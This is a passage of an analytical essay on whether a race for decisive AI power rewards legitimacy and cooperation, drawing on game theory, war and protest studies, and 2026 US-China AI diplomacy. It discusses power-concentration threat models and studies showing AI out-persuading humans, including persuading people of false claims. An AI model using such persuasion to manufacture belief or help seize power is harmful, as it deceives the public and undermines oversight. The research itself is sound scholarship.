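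A short lag can also hide a large difference in power. Suppose every developer follows the same path, the leader is a fixed time ahead, and strength doubles at regular intervals. Then

leader's strength ÷ follower's strength = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If a follower is four months behind the leader and their strength doubles every year, the leader is only 1.26 times as strong as the follower. If their strength doubles every month, the same lag makes the leader 16 times as strong. The leader is stronger than three equal followers combined once its lead exceeds about 1.6 doublings. With a four-month lag, this happens when the doubling time is below about two and a half months.

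How close the competitors are now is weak evidence about the end of the race, mainly because a large enough speedup in progress would make premise 1 false even if they stayed exactly four months apart. No benchmark measures strength in the sense used in the formula, so nobody knows today's ratio. Strength may also grow much more slowly than benchmark scores, since armies, factories and power stations take time to build.

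Rankings have another weakness, which is that they compare models the public can use. A company may have much better ones inside the building.

### Suppliers as allies

Even a developer with a long lead depends on other countries for its hardware. Nvidia, an American company, designs many of the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes them, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC needs lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial supplier of the kind used for the most advanced chips. Much of the specialised memory comes from South Korea, and Japanese companies supply important chemicals and equipment. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership meant to secure this supply chain, with Japan and South Korea among its members. It rests on a declaration of shared aims rather than an alliance treaty.

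China is weaker than the United States in chips but stronger in raw materials. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, republished by AsiaOne, 2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China was probably many years behind in building its own chip industry, though he has an interest in presenting American policy as a success. The most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was the H200, which is not Nvidia's best. But American manufacturers need Chinese minerals. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China had suspended, until late November 2026, a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China could also bring back its controls on rare earths.

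Dependence like this supports premise 1 because no country can build the most advanced AI alone, but the support is weaker than it looks.

Suppliers aren't necessarily allies. A company sells to customers it dislikes, and a strong customer can threaten a supplier as well as pay it. Suppliers may also have no say in what the customer does with the goods. ASML's machines are indispensable, but this gives Dutch voters little influence over the aims of an American or Chinese AI project.

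A contender also depends on its chip supplier only for new hardware. Chips keep working for at least some years after their maker stops selling them, so the supplier can slow a contender's growth but can't take away what it already has. A contender that needs only one more year could buy enough chips in advance.

Dependence also gives each side a reason to end it. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips. President Trump said that China would make whatever chips the United States refused to sell, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

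AI developers will still depend partly on support at home, because data centres need a great deal of electricity and land. KJZZ reports that voters from both American parties showed in the 2026 midterm elections that they opposed unrestricted building. Trump nevertheless promised to keep pushing for more data centres in the United States and to penalise companies that tried to build them abroad. If he does, fewer foreign governments will have leverage over a leading AI project, because fewer will host one.

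### Forty-three simulated races

Nobody can observe how a real race to decisive AI ends, but people have simulated one in the game *Intelligence Rising*. Teams play the governments of the United States and China and technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, which covers two years, they invest in research, negotiate, spy on one another and take public or secret actions. Many try to reach "radically transformative AI", the game's term for AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe what the three main facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

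The games mostly support premise 1. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn, so there was no single winner. In rare cases, one side gained a decisive advantage earlier through its cyber power. When one bloc pulled ahead in research, the other often led in cyber power and could steal the leader's secrets. In quite a few games, the side that was behind balanced violently, attacking the leader to stop it from finishing.

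Alliances also formed, but they were narrow. The Chinese government and the Chinese company often acted as one team and sat at the same table without being told to. American companies usually sided with the American government, but they often wanted favours in return and did more without its knowledge. Shared nationality seems to have determined who allied with whom much more than a record of honesty did.

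Cooperation across the two blocs was rare and fragile. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the AI jointly, the facilitator asked each one privately whether it was keeping the agreement. Usually at least one team with substantial research resources was not. Deception was common in most games. The teams playing companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, then neglected it near the end. In almost every game the facilitator offered the deploying team the chance to delay because of safety concerns, and no team took it.

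These results count against premises 2 and 3, since untrustworthy teams did not usually end up without allies. They are less damaging to the broader hope that cooperation is beneficial, because good endings almost always required competitors to coordinate. A good ending was most likely when competitors had built trust over years and had an agreement with rigorous verification. Individual teams still found reasons to cheat, even though cooperation was good for the world as a whole.

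The game provides only limited evidence. The designers decided how hard it is to steal secrets, how quickly research advances and whether a breakthrough becomes public, and these choices partly determine how many winners there are. Players know that the game ends the same day and that nobody will die. The findings are the facilitators' joint impressions, mostly without counts. The game also leaves out nearly all the countries that a broad coalition would include. In early versions, the designers added teams without advanced AI research of their own, but those teams had little to do and rarely changed the outcome. This may be because a leader really has little need for small allies, or because the game gave those teams nothing to bargain with.

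### Restraint without trust

The players' refusal to delay suggests that competitors will race regardless of the danger. Economic theory gives more reason for hope in some cases. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine when two companies that care only about profit would hold back without a government forcing them to.

In their model, each company chooses at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than racing. There is no danger while the more advanced company's AI stays at or below the level safety research can handle. Once it goes above that level, a disaster can happen at any time, and the rate of disaster either stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A disaster ends both companies' profits forever.

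Each company's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate *α*, and shrink with its rival's, at a smaller rate *β*. The companies can *race*, or they can *pace*, which means advancing together at the speed of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth exactly as much as it is under the actual, possibly rising, rate. What happens depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs:

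- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), lasting restraint can't work, because the extra profit from racing is worth the risk even when both companies race.
- Between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are stable. Each company does best by doing what the other does.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and universal racing is not. A company in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

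In one example, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and an effective hazard of 0.9 falls in the middle range. A company with a small lead faces a rival that always races. Slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the company and racing is worth 0.3448, so it races. If the rival were willing to slow down, the company would do better to slow down too. Whether the outcome is safety or eventual disaster therefore depends entirely on what each company expects the other to do.

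Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company can hide its progress until it has to release something, it can race during that delay while its rival paces, which gives it a lead of (1 − *g*) × the delay. With *g* = ½ and a delay of six months, the lead equals three months of progress at full speed, and the rival can't close the gap by racing afterwards.

Their formulas give the longest delay at which pacing still works. The table uses the same numbers as before, a discount rate of 3, and a rate of disaster that doesn't rise with the gap. The model's units of time don't correspond to years.

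| Rate of disaster when racing | Longest delay at which pacing works |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | pacing never works |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | any delay |

Reducing the danger from 0.9 to 0.6 cuts the tolerable delay to about a seventh of its length. Companies that see only a moderate danger therefore need to watch each other closely. Fudenberg and Koh suggest doing this through outside evaluators who follow a company's internal research.

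The model slightly supports premise 1, since it describes competitors who keep one another from getting far ahead without trust or friendship. It does not support the claim that the race favours good character. Both companies care only about their own profits, and they pace because a disaster would ruin them too.

The model also leaves out the prize that makes people worry about decisive power. A company can earn more than its rival, but it can't eliminate the rival and rule the world. Adding that prize would make racing more attractive. The model also assumes that both companies agree about how dangerous racing is, which real companies don't. In the middle range, a company that always races because it thinks the danger is small gives the other a reason to race too, so the contender most optimistic about safety could set the pace for everyone.

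### The promises of 2026

Events in 2026 prompted the model. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to "pace the frontier" so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh record that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 people had also signed an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies.

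Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. In terms of the model, these pledges are the most useful part of the companies' shared position because they would reduce how long a company can hide its progress. But neither company promised to stay at a particular pace if the other did. For now, a company that broke its promise would suffer little beyond damage to its reputation.

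The United States and China have gone through a similar sequence. In September, their governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use it to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

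Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" on AI, a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add any guardrails. But KJZZ reported that nobody had said what the guardrails would be, when negotiations would take place or how the two countries would apply them. Bessent was more specific about military AI, saying that both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reported a more general statement from Xi that the two countries should coordinate against AI's risks and keep it under human control.

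The rivalry continued. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal to test the improvement in relations. Bessent said American AI companies had to keep their lead.

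None of this amounts to a coalition. The Allies of 1941 sent one another weapons and depended on one another to keep fighting, while the United States and China are each trying to limit what the other can build. A closer comparison is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline can prevent a war that neither enemy wants, but it doesn't make them partners. The AI agreements would become more than statements if the governments published their terms, gave each other a way to check compliance and set penalties for breaking them. A later section discusses more ambitious proposals for joint projects and for AI systems that enforce treaties.

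The military rule has a more basic limitation as a safeguard against the danger Forethought describes. If one person's approval is enough, a dictator with an army of obedient machines could comply with the rule by approving each major operation. Keeping a human involved could still prevent a war that starts by machine error.

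## Legitimacy as a source of power

Premise 2 is too strong, since partners will sometimes back a contender they don't trust, as the other Allies did with Stalin. Legitimacy could still give a contender more power than its weapons and money alone would. Research on taxpayers, uprisings and wars partly supports this, but harsh rulers can be legitimate too.

### Belief, entitlement, popularity and fear

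The sociologist Max Weber, writing in the early twentieth century, considered a ruler legitimate if the people he ruled believed he had a right to their obedience. They might believe this because his family had always ruled, he seemed to have extraordinary gifts, or he had gained his office under the law. Weber didn't ask whether they were correct. Political philosophers are usually interested in *normative legitimacy*, which a ruler has if he really is entitled to rule, whatever anyone believes.

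A king could have ten million subjects who believe that God chose him, and conquer a neighbouring country of twenty million people who all consider him a thief. In Weber's sense, he would be legitimate at home but not in the conquered country. Few philosophers would say that his own subjects' faith entitled him to rule their neighbours. He might not even be popular at home, since people can hate a king's taxes and still think they ought to pay them. The conquered people would obey out of fear, and might stop when his garrison left.

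This king is a problem for premise 2 because his legitimacy at home gives him willing soldiers, and he uses them to rule people who reject him. Because they reject him, he needs a large garrison. In 1995 RAND analyst James Quinlivan noted that Britain had used about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants in Malaya and Northern Ireland. At that ratio the king needs a garrison of 400,000, or one in every 25 of his own subjects. Holding down the whole world at that ratio would take 160 million people, several times as many as all the world's armies have now.

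But conquerors have often managed with far fewer. In 1900 Britain ruled nearly 300 million people in India with fewer than 100,000 British soldiers, because Indian soldiers, officials and princes did most of the work. Many of them served for pay or position, without necessarily thinking that Britain had a right to be there. (Obedient machines, which the previous section discussed, could also fill a garrison.)

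### How belief becomes power

The simplest benefit of legitimacy is that people obey without being watched. In 1984 the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents about how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting, and he interviewed 804 of them again a year later. He reported in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people who thought the police and courts deserved obedience broke fewer laws. Fear of getting caught made much less difference, and people's own moral views mattered most. Tyler relied on what people admitted to, and the offences were mostly minor, so his results are weak evidence of whether anyone would risk their life for a government.

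In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi argued that most people will pay taxes without being forced if they think the government keeps its side of the bargain and other people are paying too. She called this *quasi-voluntary compliance*, because the government still punishes the cheats it catches. She later applied the idea to military service. During the First World War, French-speaking Canadians volunteered much less often than English-speaking ones, and most opposed the draft of 1917. Levi traced much of the difference to their distrust of a government they thought had broken its promises to them.

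Legitimacy also gives scattered supporters one claimant to rally around. When Edward VI of England died in July 1553, the Duke of Northumberland controlled London and the royal council, and he had Lady Jane Grey proclaimed queen. Mary Tudor had no army, but she was Henry VIII's daughter and Parliament had named her next in line. People across the country could guess that others would choose Mary, so they could join her without agreeing on a candidate beforehand. The council changed sides within two weeks.

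This kind of legitimacy doesn't depend on merit. Birth order confers it as well as an election does, as long as everyone knows the rule. Such legitimacy doesn't favour mild rulers either. Many Protestants supported Mary although she was a Catholic, and her government later burned about 280 Protestants for heresy.

The third benefit concerns allies more than subjects. A weak state that joins a strong one has reason to fear that its partner will dominate or abandon it. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues that a strong state can calm these fears by accepting visible limits on its power. He compares the settlements that followed the major wars ending in 1815, 1918 and 1945. After 1945 the United States tied itself to its allies through NATO and shared economic institutions, and its open political system let foreign governments follow its debates and lobby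 its officials. The allies gained some protection from American power. In return, the United States got partners that didn't band together against it, and rules that would still favour it after its lead shrank.

The Soviet threat could also explain why Western Europe stayed close to Washington. Ikenberry reasonably replies that the alliances outlived the Soviet Union, although they may have lasted out of habit. His cases also start after the war has been won, so they are better evidence about keeping partners than about winning a war with them.

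In an exchange in International Security, the political scientist Ajin Choi attributes the wartime success of democratic allies to their transparency and their veto players, meaning people or institutions whose consent a government needs before it can change policy. A partner with several veto players would find it hard to switch sides suddenly.

Visible limits are the most promising part of premise 2, because a contender has to give something up to get the benefit. But the limit itself reassures the partners, so a ruthless leader who accepted the same limit would be equally safe to join, as with the enforceable agreements in Ammann's plan. And a contender close to decisive power may soon be able to ignore any treaty.

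### Uprisings against governments

The best-known evidence that broad support defeats force comes from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They collected data on 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government or free a territory, according to Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

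Chenoweth and Stephan attributed the success of nonviolent campaigns to broad participation. Far more people can join a strike than a guerrilla army, including the old, the cautious and those with jobs to keep. A large and varied movement is also more likely to include friends and relatives of the people who keep the regime going. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) describes how Serbian security forces refused to fire on demonstrators in 2000, white business owners in South Africa came to support the anti-apartheid movement after strikes and boycotts, and professional associations stopped cooperating with Sudan's government in 2019.

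The same article extends the data to 628 campaigns up to 2019. Among the 565 that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones succeeded. But success rates have been much lower in recent years.

| | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Succeeded, since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

Chenoweth says governments may have learned to divide movements and provoke them into violence, but mainly blames changes in the movements. In the 1990s the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7% of the country's population at its peak, compared with 1.3% since 2010. Recent movements have also relied too much on demonstrations, which disrupt a regime less than a general strike does. If this is right, legitimacy is still a source of power, but fewer movements are turning it into mass participation.

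Critics have objected to how the researchers classified and selected campaigns:

- **What counts as nonviolent.** Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018), in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails*, point out that many supposedly nonviolent uprisings included riots. Egyptian protesters burned police stations in 2011, for example. The data may therefore show the advantage of unarmed crowds over armed rebels, rather than of peaceful methods over violent ones.
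- **Which campaigns get counted.** A peaceful movement that police crush in its first week may never become big enough to enter the data. Leaving out such failures makes nonviolence look more effective.
- **Which came first.** Some movements take up arms because peaceful protest has already failed against a brutal regime, as happened in Syria after 2011. Violent campaigns may then fail more often because they face worse opponents. Chenoweth replies that the nonviolent advantage remains after allowing for the type of regime, its repression and its military strength.

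For premise 2, the comparison is a bigger problem than the coding. Each campaign in these data, violent or nonviolent, is competing with a government rather than with the other kind of campaign, so the nonviolent campaigns' doubled success rate doesn't show whether the more legitimate side usually wins. Since 2010, about two in three nonviolent campaigns have fallen short of outright success. According to Peace Science Digest, 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 have faced some form of lethal violence from their opponents, up from 80% between 1900 and 2006.

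Large crowds are also an imperfect measure of legitimacy. People may join a protest because they think its leaders are entitled to govern, because they detest the current government, or because enough others have joined to make it safe. In Iran in 1979, liberals, communists and clerics all marched against the Shah, and many of them did not want to be ruled by Ayatollah Khomeini.

### Democracies at war

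An elected government has a claim to obedience that a dictatorship lacks, so the record of democracies in war might show how much legitimacy helps a country win. Reiter and Stam (2002), in *Democracies at War*, report that democracies have won more than three quarters of their wars since 1815. They argue that democracies win because leaders who need public consent avoid starting wars they might lose, and because soldiers from societies that value the individual show more initiative in battle. Reiter and Stam reject the explanations that democracies win because they are richer or because they come to one another's rescue.

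Democracies might win more wars because they are cautious about starting them, or because people fight harder for a government they think legitimate. In an earlier article on interstate wars from 1816 to 1982, Reiter and Stam reasoned that caution alone would help only democracies that attack, while legitimacy should also help those that are attacked. They found a clear advantage for democratic attackers and a weaker one for democracies under attack. Caution can't explain the weaker advantage, so legitimacy may be part of the explanation.

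The strongest criticism of these findings came from Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*. Using updated data, he found that the more democratic side had won 36 of the 51 usable wars in which one side was more democratic than the other. He then argued that many of these wars were unfair tests because a dictatorship did most of the democracies' fighting, one side was at least twice as strong on most measures, or one side cared far more about the result. The first two reasons apply to the Second World War in Europe, where the Soviet Union did most of the fighting against Germany and the Allies produced almost four times as much iron and steel as the Axis.

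Desch judged 54 of the 75 wars in the full data to be unfair tests. In the remaining 21, the more democratic side won 12 and lost 9. If each war were a coin flip, that side would win at least 12 of 21 about a third of the time, but at least 36 of 51 less than 1% of the time.

Desch also ran a simple statistical model on Reiter and Stam's 197 observations and again on the 34 he considered fair fights. The estimated benefit of each extra point on a democracy scale was almost identical, at 0.0359 and 0.0364, but the margin of error more than doubled in the smaller sample, so the second result was no longer statistically significant. His test therefore doesn't show that the advantage disappears in fair fights, because too few of them remain to settle the question.

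His other objections are harder to answer. Britain, Israel and the United States make up about 56% of the observations of the most democratic states and 75% of those states' victories, so anything unusual about these three could produce the whole pattern. Britain has won 35 of the 43 wars it has fought since 1648, many of them long before it was a democracy. Its wealth and the protection of the sea may have helped it both to win wars and to become democratic.

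Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, found that democracies' advantage in winning wars loses statistical significance once draws count as a possible outcome. He also examined President Johnson's decision to escalate the Vietnam War. Senior officials expected a long and costly stalemate, but Johnson feared that withdrawal would cause a backlash and destroy his social programmes. His dependence on voters pushed him into a war he didn't expect to win.

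In *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, Reiter (2010) replied that critics sometimes relabel democratic victories as draws because the long-term benefits were disappointing. By that standard, Germany's defeat of France in 1940 wouldn't count as a victory for a dictatorship either. He conceded that Vietnam might be an exception and that his theory has trouble with wars that governments plan in secret.

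Any remaining advantage may come mostly from allies. In *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict*, the size of a state's coalition accounts for most of the link between democracy and victory, and in some versions of the analysis for all of it. One suggested reason democracies attract more allies is that their war aims are easier to share among the winners. This gives some indirect support to premise 2, since something about democracies seems to make them easier to ally with.

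### Legitimacy that stops at the border

Dictatorships can be legitimate in Weber's sense too. Desch notes that strongly democratic and strongly autocratic states both win many wars, while states in between do worse. He suggests that the difference comes from having a settled government of either kind. Many people under a long-established monarchy accept it as rightful, so legitimacy could help in war without giving democracies any advantage.

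Nationalism is an even clearer example. Desch credits it with strengthening revolutionary France from 1789 to 1794, and Prussia and Spain, neither of which was a democracy, from 1807 to 1815. French soldiers' loyalty to their nation helped France overrun its neighbours, but it didn't make the neighbours see French rule as legitimate. Their own national loyalties later helped drive the French out.

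Japan in the Second World War came close to the example of the king. Many Japanese soldiers regarded the emperor as sacred and fought to the death for him, while most people in China and the Philippines saw Japan only as an invader. Japan's enemies had ten times its population and thirteen times its iron and steel production, so devotion at home could not save it. It lost because it had too few followers, not because its cause was too narrow. A nation with most of the world's strength could dominate outsiders who never accepted its right to do so.

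A religion or ideology that welcomes converts avoids this limit. Communist parties recruited loyal members in dozens of countries, which no purely Russian movement could have done. They divided people by belief rather than nationality, and nonbelievers could suffer badly.

A contender needs to look legitimate only to the people whose help it needs, which weakens the step from premise 2 to premise 3. If those people are mostly its own nation or fellow believers, it can win their support with aims that everyone else would find appalling. A contender that needs help from many different nations and faiths has to offer aims with wider appeal, so the need for legitimacy selects for cooperative values only to the extent that premise 1 holds.

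### Manufactured consent

Leaders can also create the support they appear to depend on. Desch discusses Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt in a debate published by H-Diplo/ISSF (2011), an online forum for historians and political scientists. The Israeli cabinet had rejected such a war the year before. On Desch's account, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion then planned the attack in secret with Britain and France. Only ten civilians knew of the operation before 25 October, and Ben-Gurion told the cabinet on the 28th, the night before it began. He publicly warned that Israelis might face slaughter, although he was privately confident of a quick victory.

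Reiter points out that the war was popular and that opposition politicians approved of it, which he takes as support for his theory. Desch doesn't dispute that it was popular, but he thinks the government made it so by misleading people. Whether people were misled may not matter much for gaining power, since soldiers can fight just as hard when the story they believe is false.

Rulers have also used court priests, schoolbooks and state television to manufacture belief in their right to rule, which is different from approval of a war. These methods are expensive or slow, and everyone gets the same message. A machine that could argue with each person separately might be much cheaper.

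### Could AI make belief cheap?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) is the largest direct comparison of human and AI persuaders so far. It covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again.

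The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, researched them for about eight hours, and could win £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did, and AI moved it by about 13 points. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the different groups of humans.

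AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When limited to roughly human length and speed, AI only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants were very bad at noticing when their partner had made something up. AI could therefore help a ruler win support for a false claim to power.

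Conversation could also change what people did, at least briefly. In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

This could be done cheaply. The study paid participants about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for 14 minutes. Paying 50 million adults at that rate would cost roughly £140 million, which a rich government could easily afford, and the AI would need to write only about 1,800 words for each person. The main difficulty would be getting people to sit through all 14 minutes.

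But the effect mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain a belief or just make people lose interest.

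There are several reasons not to treat these results as a measurement of manufactured legitimacy:

- Participants discussed single policies, such as a government might change next year. None of the experiments asked whether anyone had a right to rule, a belief that people may hold as part of their religion or national identity.
- The largest sacrifice was £1. Legitimacy is most valuable to a ruler when obedience is costly, as it is for a conscript.
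- The participants had volunteered for paid online studies, and each conversation had only one persuader. Real subjects also hear from friends, priests and the ruler's enemies.
- The conversations were private. Mary Tudor's supporters needed to know that other people would support her too, and a private chat doesn't provide that knowledge.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which AI systems persuaded voters by presenting facts and evidence. Choosing a candidate is closer to accepting a ruler than supporting a policy is, but a voter who prefers one candidate can still think the other would be entitled to govern. The review also finds conflicting evidence on whether tailoring a message to each person makes it much more persuasive.

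If every contender had equally persuasive AI, their efforts might largely cancel out, and it could become easier to destroy a rival's legitimacy than to build one's own. The danger is greater if one group controls the systems everyone uses. Hackenburg and colleagues note that companies supplying persuasive AI could decide which positions their models can be used to argue for, and this would give them influence even if every customer had equal access. A government that controlled both the AI systems and the press could keep repeating its case unanswered.

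Persuasion would probably contribute least to the kind of legitimacy Ikenberry describes, because a 14-minute conversation with a prospective ally's AI wouldn't change the facts a foreign government can check before joining an alliance. The government can read the treaty, count the ally's troops on its territory, and work out who could stop the ally from breaking its word.

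## Reciprocity, reputation and the choice of partners

People deciding whom to trust usually have less to go on than a government choosing an ally, which can count the ally's troops. They rely mainly on a person's past conduct and what others say about it. Premises 2 and 3 depend on this information being enough to keep ruthless people from winning.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In one simple version, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 3. If both cooperate, each gains 2 points, and if both defect, neither gains any. Whatever the other player does, a player ends up 1 point better off by defecting, so two selfish players who meet only once both defect.

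They may behave differently if they expect to meet again. Suppose there is the same chance of another round after each one, and one player cooperates until the other defects, then never cooperates again. If the chance is one half, the other player can expect two rounds on average and gains 4 by cooperating throughout. Defecting at once gains 3 and nothing afterwards. If the chance is only a quarter, cooperating gains 2.67, so defecting is better. Cooperation can last if

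chance of another round > cost ÷ benefit

which here means a chance above one third. Even then it may not start, because two players who expect each other to defect have no reason to cooperate.

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs that would play this kind of game against one another. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It also won a second, larger tournament, whose entrants knew the results of the first. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, Axelrod found that successful programs were never the first to defect, retaliated when the other player defected, cooperated again once the other player did, and were easy to understand. Tit-for-tat handles mistakes badly, because one accidental defection can set two copies of it retaliating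 against each other.

These tournaments are probably the most famous evidence that decency is rewarded, but tit-for-tat won them on total points. It can't outscore its opponent in any match, because it defects only after the opponent has. A program can narrowly lose every match and still win a tournament, but a contender that finishes narrowly behind in a race for decisive power has lost.

*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) similarly distinguishes "partner" strategies, which are generous and do well in large populations, from "rival" strategies, which never let the other player get ahead and do well in head-to-head matches. Murase and Baek found some strategies that are both, so a contender can be a good partner without letting anyone exploit it.

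### Extortion and generosity

Researchers long assumed that no simple rule could force an unfair share on the other player in this game. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that such rules exist. Their payoffs were 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when one player exploits the other. In one of their examples, the extortioner looks only at the previous round and cooperates with a probability of

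- 11/13 if both players cooperated,
- 1/2 if only the extortioner cooperated,
- 7/26 if only the other player cooperated,
- 0 if both defected.

Over a long game, the extortioner's average gain above 1 is three times the other player's, whatever the other player does. The victim does best by cooperating every time, even though the extortioner still defects in four rounds out of eleven. The extortioner then averages 3.73 per round and the victim 1.91. That is less than the 3 the victim would get from fair cooperation but more than the 1 it would get from constant mutual defection, so a victim who only tries to maximize its own score will submit.

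A victim who realises that the extortioner also wants something can refuse to cooperate until the demands fall. Refusing hurts both of them, and it achieves nothing if the extortioner can't or won't change.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied populations whose members copy successful strategies. Extortioners do badly in these populations because they end up defecting against each other when they meet. *Generous* strategies do much better. They cooperate fully with a cooperator and punish a defector so mildly that they lose more than the defector does. In simulations with 100 players, a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, populations that began with extortion moved to generosity. When Stewart and Plotkin allowed every strategy that remembers one round, populations spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous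 strategies as chance would predict.

Very small populations are an exception, which matters because a race for decisive power may have only a few contenders. For the simplest generous strategies, Stewart and Plotkin give a limit on how generous a player can be without losing out to a rival strategy. In a population of *N*, a defector must lose at least

(*N* + 1) ÷ (2*N* − 1)

times as much as the generous player, compared with what both would get from mutual cooperation. With 100 players, this is about half, so the generous player can afford to lose nearly twice as much as the defector. With four players, it can afford to lose only 1.4 times as much. With two, there is no room for generosity at all.

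*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) likewise concludes that extortion can't be the final outcome of evolution, although it can help cooperation get started. It also suggests that a host species might be able to exploit the microbes living inside it, because the microbes evolve much faster and so do most of the adapting. A powerful contender might gain a similar advantage by refusing to change while everyone else adapts to it.

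People resist extortion more than the simplest models assume. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, found that extortioners outscored each person they played but earned less than generous players did. People refused to cooperate fully with extortioners, even though refusing cost them money. But *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion earned more than generosity in long games in which people knew they were playing a computer. Perhaps people resist mainly when they think they can change the other player's behaviour. If so, a contender could extort more by leaving its threats to a machine that nobody can persuade. Rewarding the more competitive player with extra gain also favours extortion, according to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher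 competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, and a race with a prize for the winner does this.

### Reputation and leaving

Most pairs of people in a large group rarely meet twice. People can still reward good behaviour by helping those who have helped others, so that someone who betrays one partner loses many future ones.

This requires onlookers to judge actions as well as remember them. If Anna refuses to help Ben, they need to know whether Ben deserved help. Otherwise, if Ben is a cheat, Anna damages her own reputation by punishing him. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* therefore describes a social norm as having two parts, a rule for how to treat people with good and bad reputations and a rule for updating the reputation of whoever acts on it. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) describes a norm that did well in simulations.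 It gives people a good reputation for refusing to help people with bad reputations and a bad one for helping them.

Premise 3 needs something like stern-judging, because a ruthless contender loses little if its partners don't lose standing for dealing with it. Great powers don't seem to follow this norm consistently. Britain and the United States armed Stalin in 1941, and few of their other allies thought less of them for it.

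*Partner choice* means picking allies by their record and leaving those who treat allies badly. It works even without an agreed norm. In a 2007 experiment by the psychologists Pat Barclay and Robb Willer, people gave more when an observer could choose whom to play with next, and observers tended to choose the more generous players.

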